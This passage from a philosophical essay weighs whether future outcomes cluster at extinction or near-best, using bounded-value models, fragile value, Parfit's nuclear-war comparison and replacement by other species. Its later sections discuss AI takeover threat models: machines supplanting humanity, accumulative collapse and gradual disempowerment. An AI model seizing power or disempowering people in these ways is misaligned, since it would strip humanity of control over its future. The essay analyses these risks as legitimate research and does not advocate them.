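Surveys measure values directly but cover a much shorter time. In *Worldwide Divergence of Values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed World Values Survey answers from about 406,000 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They found that countries' values had moved apart overall, especially on tolerance and self-expression, with the widest gap opening between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. However, the values of neighbouring countries had become more alike.

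The same survey also shows that values tend to become more secular and more focused on self-expression as countries grow richer. The two findings are compatible, because if one country begins this change fifty years before another, the gap between them widens at first and closes later. But this can't be the whole explanation if geographic distance is becoming more important to how similar countries' values are. Forty-one years of surveys are too few to show whether the regional differences will last.

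Biologists, unlike historians, can run history more than once. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestor, and they have evolved separately in identical conditions since. All twelve adapted in broadly similar ways, growing faster and developing larger cells. But only one evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical present in all twelve flasks, and that took about 31,500 generations.

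Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation*, restarted evolution from frozen samples of an *E. coli* population that had evolved the ability to feed on citrate. The ability never reappeared in trillions of cells grown from the original ancestor or from samples taken in the first 15,000 generations, but it did in some populations grown from later samples. An earlier mutation, with no visible effect at the time, had apparently made it possible. The experiment shows that even when selection pushes separate populations in the same direction, an early accident can leave lasting differences between them. But bacteria can't reflect on their history or copy useful ideas from other populations, so their differences may last longer than those between human societies.

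Similar outcomes can also mislead. *Convergent Evolution as Natural Experiment* (Powell and Mariscal, 2015) argues that repeated evolution is strong evidence of a general tendency only if the cases are sufficiently independent. Closely related species may evolve the same trait because they inherited the same developmental machinery. Human societies share a common biology and have traded with, conquered and imitated one another for thousands of years, so the spread of democracy to dozens of countries is much weaker evidence of a general tendency than dozens of independent cases would be.

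The Americas and Eurasia are closer to independent cases, since their peoples had almost no contact for more than ten thousand years. Both developed farming, cities, writing and empires. European conquest ended their independent development in the sixteenth century, before anyone could see whether their moral values would also have become more alike.

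## How value is spread across possible futures

Surviving civilisations could have very different constitutions and religions and still be about equally good, much as people can lead good lives in very different ways. Nearly all surviving futures would then be close to the top of the scale of value, and Dichotomy could be true even though the civilisations' values had not converged.

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) uses gambles to define a scale for comparing the value of futures. Extinction has a value of 0, and the best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has a value of 1. A future is worth 0.5 if getting it for certain is as good as a gamble with a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction. The paper calls a moral view easygoing if many likely futures score above 0.5 without anyone making a serious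 effort to bring about the best ones, and fussy if hardly any do.

### Whether value has an upper limit

Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all very happy and free to live as they like. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. It seems absurd to give this up for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

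That reaction shows only that the common-sense utopia is worth more than 0.001. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a forum summary by MacAskill and finm (2025), describes a stronger intuition that favours the utopia over even a 10% chance of the best future, which puts its value above 0.1. To think it near-best, we would have to prefer it to a 90% chance of the best feasible future, which is much less clearly the common-sense choice.

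Still, the intuition suggests that value might have an upper limit. In bounded total utilitarianism, the value of an outcome o is:

V(o) = f(Σ v_i(o))

Here v_i(o) is the wellbeing of individual i in that outcome, or zero if i never exists, and Σ sums everyone's wellbeing. The function f always increases with total wellbeing but never passes some limit.

For example, let f(W) = W/(W + 1), and suppose the common-sense utopia contains four units of wellbeing, which gives it a value of 0.8. A civilisation ten times as large has a value of 0.98, and one a thousand times as large has a value of 0.9998. Almost any happy civilisation that survives and grows will end up between 0.8 and 1. The upper limit of 1 also avoids fanaticism, because no payoff can be big enough to make up for a sufficiently tiny probability.

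This supports Dichotomy only if the limit falls within a fairly narrow range. If it took a million times as much wellbeing to reach any given level, the common-sense utopia would score only 0.000004, and larger civilisations could score anywhere on the scale. But if the wellbeing in the world so far already scored 0.99, survival would add very little, and longtermists would lose their main reason for worrying about extinction.

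Bounded views also violate separability, the principle that the best action doesn't depend on the welfare of people it can't affect. Each unit of wellbeing adds less value than the one before, so the value of helping somebody today depends on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt or live in distant galaxies. If aliens have already supplied 10,000 units, adding 40 more does almost exactly ten times as much good as adding 4, because value rises in nearly a straight line over such a short stretch. So in a big enough universe, someone who believes in bounded value should act almost as if value had no limit.

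People who think value is bounded could avoid this by applying the limit only to the difference that humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such views can favour one option even when another gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value.

The hardest problem is that badness doesn't seem to have a matching limit. Forethought imagines a future in which all the resources of the solar system support beings who suffer terribly throughout very long lives. Someone could build a technology that might end civilisation painlessly before this happens, but would otherwise make the hell ten times as large. If the larger hell is ten times as bad, the technology is worth building only when the chance of a painless end is above 90%. (The paper puts this chance below 10%, which looks like a slip.) Forethought finds it fairly plausible that badness grows in proportion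 to size in this way.

The accessible universe contains about 10^22 star systems. If the happiness of one solar system is enough to bring value close to its upper limit, and badness has no limit, the worst feasible future is more than 10^22 times as bad as the best is good. A probability of just one in 10^22 for that future would make humanity's survival bad in expectation, so the view would support extinction rather than Maxipok.

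Some beings might be unable to end their lives to escape suffering, and someone might create suffering deliberately to carry out a threat. So even if beings who could end their lives wouldn't go on suffering in such numbers, it would be hard to be confident that the probability is as low as one in 10^22.

A bounded view also needs a way to combine good and bad things. It can subtract the bad from the good and then apply f, or apply f to each separately and then subtract. Ten units of good and one of bad are worth 0.9 by the first method and 0.41 by the second. Five units of good with nothing bad are worth 0.83 by both, so the future with some bad in it is better by the first method and worse by the second.

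If we apply f to the good and the bad separately, one star system full of misery among 10^22 happy ones lowers the future's value by 0.8, to 0.2. If we subtract the bad from the good before applying f, a million galaxies of misery could exactly cancel a huge number of happy galaxies, and adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would then raise the total from 0 to 0.8. Moorhouse and MacAskill think both results give reason to doubt that a plausible view makes a great future easy to reach.

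In the discussion of the summary by MacAskill and finm, a reader suggested multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population that grows more and more slowly. One more happy star system would then change almost nothing, because the average would stay close to zero. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed such a view. MacAskill agreed that it avoids the sudden jump, but said it still violates separability and would probably imply that near-term extinction is very good in expectation.

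### Whether the best uses of resources are far better than the rest

If value has no upper limit, scale matters enormously. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies. If value is proportional to resources, an ideal society confined to the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Even a civilisation that settled all of these galaxies could achieve very little if it used their resources badly.

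Forethought calls the hypothetical good that yields the most value per unit of resources "valorium". For someone who thinks only pleasure matters, it might be the kind of computer that produces the most bliss per joule. One of the three reasons for believing Dichotomy was that the best uses of resources may be vastly better than almost all other likely uses. Forethought calls this claim the Extremity of the Best.

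MacAskill and Assadi make the claim precise using three probability distributions of efficiency, meaning moral value per unit of resources:

- **D** covers the ways people are likely to use resources, assuming no near-term extinction.
- **D\*** keeps only the uses in D with positive value, and leaves out any that are at least 90% as efficient as the use at the 99.9th percentile of D.
- **D°** keeps only the uses that are at least 90% as efficient as the best one in D.

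The Extremity of the Best holds if the average efficiency in D° (roughly, the best uses) is more than a thousand times the average in D\* (roughly, the ordinary good uses).

Almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, but that tells us little about which ones are likely, so the definition covers only likely uses. For example, almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car, but General Motors routinely makes cars.

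It also isn't enough to show that efficiency has a "heavy tail", meaning that extreme values are fairly common. Suppose the logarithms of the positive efficiencies follow a bell curve, and only one use in a million counts among the best. The best uses are then about 70 times as good as the ordinary ones if one standard deviation multiplies efficiency by 2.7, and about 2,000 times as good if it multiplies efficiency by 7.4. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and physics must set some upper limit.

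Some people describe experiences that seem to support the claim. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Fyodor Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. If ten seconds of that bliss were worth ten ordinary years, each second would be worth about thirty million ordinary ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that either man would have made the trade.

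In a preliminary survey that asked people about the two most intense experiences of their lives, over half said the most intense was at least twice as intense as the second. If these ratings are accurate, they fit a very uneven distribution, in which doubling the intensity halves the number of experiences that reach it. If intensity followed a bell curve, the top two out of many thousands of experiences would usually be almost equal. But the survey relied on people's ability to put numbers on their memories, and an experience that is twice as intense isn't necessarily twice as good.

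Research on perception points the other way. According to Weber-Fechner laws, the felt intensity of a light, sound or weight grows roughly with the logarithm of its physical intensity. Some evidence suggests that pleasant feelings follow the same pattern. If each tenfold increase in input adds one unit of pleasure, a thousand units requires an input of 10^1000. But a law like this might hold only within each kind of experience. Forethought suggests that holding a newborn could be vastly better than eating ice cream, even if holding twins is less than twice as good as holding one baby.

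Forethought also asks readers to choose between two options. The first is a guaranteed ten years in which every moment is as good as the best experiences of your life. The second is a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, and otherwise ten years of experience that is neutral overall. Most people would probably take the guarantee, which suggests they don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have known. Forethought then replaces the gamble with a certain three days of the best possible experience, followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. The first option still looks at least as good, so a dislike of risk can't fully explain the preference.

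These choices count less against the Extremity of the Best than they seem to. They compare the best possible experience with the best human ones, but the definition compares it with the average of ordinary good uses. If the best moments of a human life are fifty times as good as ordinary pleasant ones, the best possible experience only has to be twenty times as good as those best moments to pass the thousandfold test.

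People may also be unable to imagine what other minds could feel. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes, but it can't gain anything comparable in that time, so natural selection favored terrible pain more strongly than equally intense joy. Minds with a different origin might be able to feel joy as intense as our worst pain.

All of this evidence is about experience, and other theories of wellbeing are even harder to apply. If wellbeing is getting what you want, we need a way to compare the strength of desires in very different minds. If appreciating beauty is good in itself, it isn't obvious how to tell whether the deepest possible appreciation is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset. Forethought therefore stays agnostic about the Extremity of the Best. *No Easy Eutopia*, which MacAskill also co-wrote, argues more confidently that value per unit of resources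 is very unevenly distributed.

### Fragile value

One reason most uses of resources might be nearly worthless is that a good future needs several ingredients at once. *Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) claims that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by goals that reliably inherit the details of human morality. For instance, an AI whose designers left out boredom might fill the universe with repetitions of a single wonderful experience.

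*On the fragility of values*, an online post, argues that values are fragile while people are defining them but reasonably robust once fully spelled out. An AI that maximised the correct values plus an unrelated goal with little weight would still create a good world, because it would give up little of what we care about to pursue that goal. This argument applies if the AI's makers add a worthless goal, but not if they leave out an essential value.

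In the discussion of the post, a critic pointed out that people can produce a lot of something without trying to maximise it, as they do with carbon dioxide. An AI might likewise preserve knowledge or cooperation because they are useful for its other goals. It is less likely to preserve things with no practical use, and a very advanced civilisation might find more efficient substitutes for what is useful now.

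Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the same idea to futures that humans control. They list mistakes that could ruin even a rich society where everyone gets most of what they want. People might own digital minds, or give them so many votes that the digital minds take over and abandon everything distinctively human. People might create billions of blissful creatures when friendship and knowledge are what matter, or pursue friendship and knowledge when only bliss matters. Often, no option would be acceptable to every reasonable moral view.

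Their simplest model treats the value of the future as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A future that scores 0.95 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth has an average score of 0.77 but a value of 0.04. With five factors, the expected value is 1/2^5, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile has a value of about 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile about 0.48.

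The model supports only half of Dichotomy. Many futures cluster near zero, with about 92% worth less than 0.1, but there is no second cluster near the top. Futures worth between 0.1 and 0.9 account for nearly half of the expected value, and those above 0.9 account for almost none of it. Raising one factor by 10% in every future would raise the expected value by 10%. Fragile value is therefore compatible with the view that the future varies by degrees.

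The model's results depend heavily on the factors being independent. If all five always had the same score, because a society's judgement affected them all equally, the expected value would be 1/6, more than five times as high. Far more futures would also be close to ideal.

Carl Shulman raised a related objection in the discussion of the summary by MacAskill and finm. He argued that if value is extremely fragile, correcting one mistake still leaves many others, so even multiplying the value of the future by ten achieves very little. He saw more to gain in worlds where better reasoning, bargaining and wealth would lead people to get things right systematically. In those worlds, the most valuable work would be preventing a disaster, such as a whimsical permanent dictatorship, from spoiling an otherwise good future.

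MacAskill replied that the objection depends on the number of factors. It works if there are a hundred, but if there are only five, a society might already have four of them right. He agreed that people should concentrate on worlds where future beings would converge on good values. Rare outcomes can become common when people aim for them. Forethought points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers try to build them.

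### Dividing the future between groups

Even if nearly all the value comes from one use of resources, people may put only some of their resources to that use. Suppose several groups settle space, and those with good aims control 30% of all resources. If the other groups produce almost nothing of value, the future achieves about 30% of its potential. Each additional percentage point of resources that the groups with good aims control raises that figure by about one percentage point.

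Forethought considers this one of its two most general arguments against Dichotomy. The argument works even if the Extremity of the Best is true and most societies converge on something excellent, as long as some large groups don't. It also applies within a group, because individuals might spend part of their wealth on what is best and the rest on themselves. However, the argument requires the shares to last, which is more likely if groups can easily defend the territory they settle.

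MacAskill and Assadi's formula lets us compare this with reducing existential risk. Suppose there is a 90% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and that the good groups will hold 30% of resources if we avoid it. Lowering the risk by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.003, to the expected value of the future. Giving the good groups one more percentage point of resources adds 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.009, which is three times as much. But either change might be far harder to achieve than the other.

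If value is bounded, the good groups might bring the future close to the upper limit with only 30% of resources. But if the other groups produce things that are actively bad, the overall outcome could be anywhere from quite good to terrible.

The argument looks weaker if there are very many groups. Suppose a million groups receive equal shares, and each independently has a 30% chance of having good aims. The good groups will then almost certainly control between 29.8% and 30.2% of resources. All surviving futures would be worth nearly the same, and winning over one group would add only a millionth to the total. Ensuring that civilisation survived until the division would matter most.

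This objection holds if the groups form their values independently and nobody can influence many of them at once, but not if they share something important, such as the same AI advisers or a treaty that decides who may settle space. If a change in the treaty raised each group's chance of having good aims from 30% to 31%, the future as a whole would improve by about one percentage point, however many groups there were. A shared influence also makes possible futures more varied. If the advisers are equally likely to leave 20% or 40% of groups with good aims, adding more groups won't bring those two outcomes any closer together.

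With fewer groups, the share with good aims varies a lot by chance alone. If there are ten, its standard deviation is about 14 percentage points.

### Uncertainty about how value is spread

Someone who is unsure whether Dichotomy is true should average over the possibilities. Suppose they think it has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, half of all futures are worth 0 and half are worth 1. If it is false, suppose futures are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average then puts a quarter of the probability at 0, a quarter at 1, and spreads the remaining half evenly between them. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* calls this kind of uncertainty perhaps the deepest problem for Dichotomy.

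But the calculation assumes that a perfect future is equally valuable whether or not Dichotomy is true. Suppose the best future would be worth 1,000 if Dichotomy were true and only 1 if it were false. All the futures in which it is false would then lie within the lowest thousandth of the scale. They would be almost indistinguishable from worthless futures, and the distribution would again have two sharp peaks.

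One argument for such a difference in stakes is that nothing would matter as much without moral truths to make civilisations converge. Forethought answers that moral truths wouldn't guarantee convergence, because people could ignore them. It also sees no reason to think that the best future would be better if value were bounded, and none of the methods it considers for comparing moral theories implies that it would be.

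The Extremity of the Best is a more difficult case. Suppose two theories agree about how bad it is to stub your toe. Under the first, the best use of resources is 10 times as good as ordinary uses, and under the second it is 1,000 times as good. If we use that harm as a common unit, the second theory has much higher stakes. With 90% confidence in the first and 10% in the second, the expected value of the best use is 109 units, and 100 of those come from the less likely theory.

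Forethought worries that this reasoning leads to fanaticism. If we give a 1% chance to a theory on which the best use is 100,000 times as good, that theory adds 1,000 units to the expected value. A second theory, with a 0.1% chance of being right, on which the best use is ten billion times as good, adds ten million. As long as our confidence falls more slowly than the stakes rise, the most extreme theory we can think of will dominate the total.

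We could instead assume that all theories agree on the difference between extinction and the best feasible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with three theories:

| Future | Value has no limits | Upper and lower limits | Upper limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

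Someone equally confident in all three theories would value the common-sense utopia at about 0.53, well within the middle of the range, even though it is nearly worthless on one theory and very good on the other two.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think this method is implausible because it depends on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Under this method, someone who learned this should have given the unlimited theory less than a billionth of its previous weight when judging a project of fixed size.

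They prefer two other approaches. One adjusts the theories so that value has the same variance on each. The other compares theories in pairs. Suffering seems to be equally bad on the unlimited theory and the one with only an upper limit, and the best future seems to be equally good on the two theories with an upper limit. Both approaches give the unlimited theory higher stakes than the others in choices between good futures. If its stakes were a thousand times higher, the common-sense utopia would be worth only about 0.002.

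The choice of method can also reverse practical advice. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious plan with a bold one. The cautious plan has a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The bold plan has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Setting the best feasible future at 1 on every theory makes the bold plan far worse than extinction, because of the −10,000. Equalising the variance slightly favours the cautious plan, and comparing theories in pairs strongly favours the bold one.

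Philosophers haven't agreed on a method, or on whether such comparisons make sense. But even if the unlimited theory gets nearly all the weight, and the common-sense utopia counts for almost nothing, futures of intermediate value remain possible. On that theory, a civilisation that puts 30% of the galaxies to their best use achieves about 30% of the value it could.

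## How discrete an outcome extinction is

A civilisation that survives might achieve 5%, 30% or 95% of what it could, but one that has ended seems to achieve nothing more. Bostrom called extinction "quite dichotomous", and people who think surviving futures vary by degrees mostly agree. How sharp the line is between extinction and survival depends on what would come after extinction and on who counts as a survivor.

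### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite.

Today the first war would kill about 7.9 billion people, and the second would kill 80 million more. Parfit cared so much about the 80 million because of what could follow if they lived. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that possible history were scaled down to a day, civilisation so far would take up a fraction of a second.

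Parfit thought two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would mourn the lost happiness. Others think the sum of happiness matters little, and care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. They would mourn the loss of the highest achievements in these areas, which he expected in future centuries. This second reason doesn't require adding up lives, so people who distrust the enormous population figures can still accept it.

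Parfit was probably right that most people see a greater difference between peace and a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone than between that catastrophe and extinction. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported a study that put versions of his comparison to 1,251 members of the British public. In the first group, which considered catastrophes killing 80% and 100% of the population, fewer than a quarter saw the greater difference between the two catastrophes. Yet in an earlier part of the research, almost 80% of people had said that extinction would be bad.

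The second war is different because nobody is left to recover from it. Persistence sceptics make an exception for the end of civilisation for the same reason.

### Whether the survivors would recover

Parfit's comparison depends heavily on the assumption that the survivors of the first war eventually recover and make use of their billion years. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, a page accompanying a podcast interview, states the assumption of recovery explicitly.

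Let r be the chance of recovery, and let q be the value of a recovered future compared with the future that peace would have brought. If peace is worth 1 in the long term and extinction 0, the expected value after the first war is rq. Going from peace to the first war loses 1 − rq of that value, and going from the first war to the second loses the remaining rq. So if we look only at the long term, Parfit's ranking is correct only when rq is above one half.

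If humanity has a 90% chance of recovering from a war that kills 99% of people, and a recovered future would be 80% as good as one without the war, then the war removes 28% of the future's expected value. Killing the remaining 1% removes the other 72%, a loss about two and a half times as large. If the chance of recovery is only 60%, the second loss falls to 48%, and the war that kills 99% accounts for more than half of the total.

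History gives some grounds for optimism about r. Farming, cities and empires each arose independently more than once. Eighty million survivors would be many times the number of people alive when farming began, and they would inherit crops, tools and books. But industrialisation began once and then spread by imitation, so we have only one case to judge from. We have also already used much of the coal and oil that is easiest to reach. And the number of survivors might soon fall if the war had ruined harvests or left people scattered in groups too small to support one another.

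Slow recovery would matter much less than failure to recover. Ten thousand years of rebuilding is only 0.001% of a billion.

The quality of the recovered future is harder to judge. If surviving civilisations tend to converge, q is close to 1. If the abolition of slavery depended on unusual circumstances, as Forethought suspects it may have, a rebuilt society might never abolish it. Someone who thinks our present values are better than those people usually arrive at should put q below 1, while someone who thinks they are worse could put it above 1. Anyone who put q above 1 and was also sure of recovery would have to say that the war improved the long-term future, which most people would take as a sign that the estimate was wrong.

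Survivors would keep their languages, religions and memories, so they would not be rebuilding from nothing. But in the urn model, an extra ball matters more when there are few balls, and a war like this would leave the urn nearly empty. The beliefs of whoever happened to survive, and the rules they chose in their first few generations, could have far more influence than the same beliefs and rules have today.

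If extinction is difficult to bring about, catastrophes that leave survivors could account for most of the long-term danger. A participant in *Discussion Thread*, an online debate about whether to prevent extinction or improve the futures in which we survive, called human extinction "very hard" and said that much of the risk from global catastrophes comes from other outcomes. For example, if wars that kill 99% of people are twenty times as likely as wars that kill everyone, and a war with survivors destroys a tenth as much of the future's expected value as extinction would, then the wars with survivors account for twice the expected loss.

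If we define an existential catastrophe as the loss of more than half the future's expected value, such a war would count as one whenever it pushed rq below one half, even if the survivors later recovered completely.

### Whether somebody else would take our place

Human extinction may leave the future less empty than Parfit supposed. In Forethought's essay on path dependence, MacAskill considers the case where humans die out but most other mammals survive. The Earth would stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and he thinks it more than 50% likely that in that time another species would develop high intelligence, technology and a culture that builds on what earlier generations learned. If none did, or if the catastrophe killed all life on Earth, he thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe.

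If both chances are exactly 50%, our region stays empty after human extinction only a quarter of the time. In the other three quarters of cases, preventing extinction changes only who lives here. If the replacements would be just as good as we are, preventing extinction is worth 75% less than it would be if the region were certain to stay empty without us.

More generally, let R be the chance of a replacement and k its value, where a human civilisation is worth 1. Preventing extinction is then worth 1 − Rk. The table shows this as a percentage of its worth if no replacement were possible.

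| Chance of each kind of replacement | Replacement half as good | Equally good | Half as good again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 91% | 81% | 72% |
| 50% | 63% | 25% | −13% |
| 90% | 51% | 1% | −49% |

At MacAskill's odds, preventing extinction becomes harmful if any civilisation that replaced ours would be more than a third better. So to judge whether preventing extinction is good, we have to compare human civilisation both with no civilisation at all and with civilisations that nobody has ever seen.

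Some evidence favours the lower odds. Complex animals have lived on Earth for more than half a billion years, and only one species has built a technological civilisation. Our own existence is weak evidence about how likely that was, since nobody would be wondering about it on a planet where it never happened. No one has detected a civilisation elsewhere, either. On the other hand, apes, crows and octopuses are fairly clever, and a disaster that killed only humans would leave complex cells and large brains in place. That makes a second civilisation on Earth more likely than a first one on a planet that starts without life.

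The chances of re-evolution and of aliens are also connected. If mammals went hundreds of millions of years without producing another civilisation, that would be evidence that intelligence like ours is rare, which would make aliens less likely too. MacAskill uses about 50% for aliens both in that case and if all life on Earth dies, but the figure should probably be lower in the first case. With a 50% chance of re-evolution and only a 20% chance of aliens if it fails, our region stays empty 40% of the time, and the value of preventing extinction falls by 60% instead of 75%.

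Replacements might also arrive late. If a civilisation confined to Earth could last 500 million years, a species that took 200 million years to appear would have only 60% of that time, however good it was. Much also depends on the disaster. A disease that infected only humans would leave other mammals alive, while an asteroid large enough to kill every human would probably kill many other mammals too.

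A 75% cut to 10^16 future lives still leaves 2.5 quadrillion at stake, so replacement hardly weakens the case for preventing extinction compared with ordinary philanthropy. Replacement matters more when preventing extinction is compared with improving the future. Someone who thinks that nobody can predict the quality of distant civilisations might treat humans, aliens and descendants of raccoons as equally good in expectation. They would still have a reason to prevent extinction, but it would be only a quarter as strong.

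Replacement also raises a problem for the definition of existential catastrophe, which refers to Earth-originating intelligent life. That would include a civilisation of raccoons but not one of aliens, even though a civilisation's value doesn't depend on where it began.

### When machines carry on

Humanity seems most likely to be replaced after an AI takeover, because the machines that caused the disaster could take our place. If they carried on with a civilisation of their own, as MacAskill expects, we can call the takeover a long-term loss only if we think their civilisation would be worse than a human-controlled one.

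He suspects that most readers do think so, but asks why they would trust this judgement while refusing to judge whether, say, American or Chinese dominance established this century would lead to a better future. If a human future is worth 1 and a machine future 0.8, lowering the chance of takeover by one percentage point adds 0.002. Moving one percentage point of probability from the worse to the better of two futures led by rival countries adds the same amount if those futures are also worth 1 and 0.8.

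One answer is that human futures resemble each other much more than any of them resembles a machine future. We know something about what people enjoy and regret, and almost nothing about whether an AI system would enjoy anything. MacAskill replies that human futures probably also differ dramatically in value. Both claims could be true, since a machine future might be worth nearly nothing while human futures range from 0.05 to 0.9. An AI takeover would then be bad, and the contest between countries would still matter.

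Participants in *Discussion Thread* disagreed about what counted as extinction in the question they were voting on. The organisers had defined "our" extinction as the end of Earth-originating intelligent life. One participant objected that, under this definition, an AI could kill every human without causing extinction, and decided to ignore it. Another accepted the definition and concluded that work on AI risk is almost entirely about improving futures in which "we" survive.

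An organiser suggested counting a world of morally valuable digital minds as survival, and a world run by AI that is neither conscious nor morally valuable as extinction. A participant replied that people would then disagree about what extinction is whenever they disagreed about ethics. The participant also asked about a world in which some small component of the AI system had a little moral value.

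That last question makes extinction a much less discrete outcome. If machine minds can matter more or less, or if some of them matter and others don't, there is a continuous range of futures between a thriving digital civilisation and a world of active machines that don't matter at all. The value that Parfit feared losing could then survive in any proportion, even though human bodies either exist or don't.

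An AI takeover also need not leave humans powerless. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that even if AI systems might seize vast power, it doesn't follow that humanity would lose its own. Whether it would depends partly on whether we measure power absolutely or as a share of the total. If humans kept 1% of all resources while the total grew a thousandfold, they would have ten times as much as they do now. But if the value of the future is proportional to the resources put to good use, and the AI systems make nothing worthwhile with the rest, 99% of the future's potential value would still be lost.

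### Accumulating damage

All these cases involve a datable event, such as a war or a seizure of power. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the usual picture of AI catastrophe "decisive", meaning that a very powerful system causes an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. She contrasts this with an "accumulative" route, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event triggers a collapse it can't recover from.

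Her illustration takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has weakened democracy. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. People no longer trust official information, so governments can't restore order or work together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

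A healthier society might have got through the same attack with a few terrible weeks. Slow damage can push a society past a threshold where it collapses. Suppose a society collapses whenever a shock exceeds its resilience, and the chance of a shock larger than s in any year is e^(−s). With a resilience of 10, the chance of collapse is about one in 22,000 a year. At 5 it is one in 148, and at 2 it is about one in seven. A gradual fall in resilience from 10 to 2 therefore makes collapse in any given year about 3,000 times as likely, even if nothing dramatic happens during the decline.

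In this model, gradual damage leads to a discrete outcome. A believer in Dichotomy could accept the whole model and see ordinary work on misinformation or unemployment as making the good cluster slightly more likely.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that no past collapse of a civilisation has caused extinction or proved impossible to recover from. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a much weaker reason to expect it to be permanent. A global collapse would leave no unaffected region to help the others, but it could still leave hundreds of millions of people with farmland and libraries. Her scenario is an existential catastrophe only if r, the chance of recovery, is low, and she doesn't establish that.

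She also answers critics who think her account is too complex to be useful. She says this complexity is a reason to monitor how harms combine and to look for warning signs before a threshold is crossed. She accepts that much of that work remains to be done, including simulations to test the hypothesis. Until then, her account describes a way things could go wrong, but we can't use it to judge how likely that is.

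### Losing control without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how humanity could lose control slowly, without a final collapse. As Jedlička summarises it in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), AI systems take over work and economic decisions, produce much of the culture that shapes what people want, and run a state that functions well without democratic participation. Institutions serve human interests less and less, until nobody can reverse the change. Kulveit and colleagues think this could permanently disempower humanity, which would be an existential catastrophe, without any sudden jump in what AI can do.

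Here the threshold is the point after which people can no longer reverse course. If humans control the whole economy today, lose three percentage points a year, and can reclaim control only while they hold at least 40%, their last chance comes in year 20, even though year 21 looks almost the same. In practice nobody would know where the threshold was, and it might differ between the economy, the state and culture.

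Outcomes could vary enormously after a gradual loss of control passes the point of no return. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one pathway, based on such a scenario, in which AI displaces workers until people can't afford the basic necessities of survival. But humans might also live comfortably with no influence, or permanently keep a third of the world's resources. If machines did nothing valuable with the other two thirds, the latter future would be worth about a third of what it could have been. So a gradual loss of control can have a point of no return and still produce the intermediate outcomes that Dichotomy rules out.

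The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the economic part of the argument unconvincing as stated, because even if people may no longer earn wages, some will still own capital that brings them a large income. The essay says these owners will be only a small fraction of humanity, so the objection is stronger against the claim that all humans will be disempowered than against the claim that most will. Owners also depend on the state to protect their property. Workers who lose their savings can still earn wages, but in an automated economy almost nobody who lost their investments could.

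Jedlička objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group treat technology as the driving force and describe only feedback that makes matters worse. He says their scenarios show society heading for catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas he expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight back. The objection is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries and describes citizens resisting surveillance, though in her account their resistance provokes more surveillance. But it is a serious problem for any forecast that only extends current trends for decades.

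Opposing a gradual loss of control to AI wouldn't necessarily make it safer. Jedlička thinks that just expecting very advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives. The English monarchy's loss of power looks gradual from a distance, but it happened partly because one king was executed and another was deposed. If people noticed they were losing control and fought to keep it, they might stop the process early, or they might start a war. If they fought after AI systems had become strong enough to win, the gradual route would end in a sudden takeover after all.

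## What history shows about lasting effects

Persistence sceptics expect later people to undo the effects of anything short of the end of civilisation, and history offers some evidence of how often this happens. Over the past 25 years, economists have studied whether places and peoples affected by an event centuries ago still differ from those it missed. If the differences remain, societies may change more slowly than the sceptics assume.

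### Forced labour, slave raids, ploughs and pogroms

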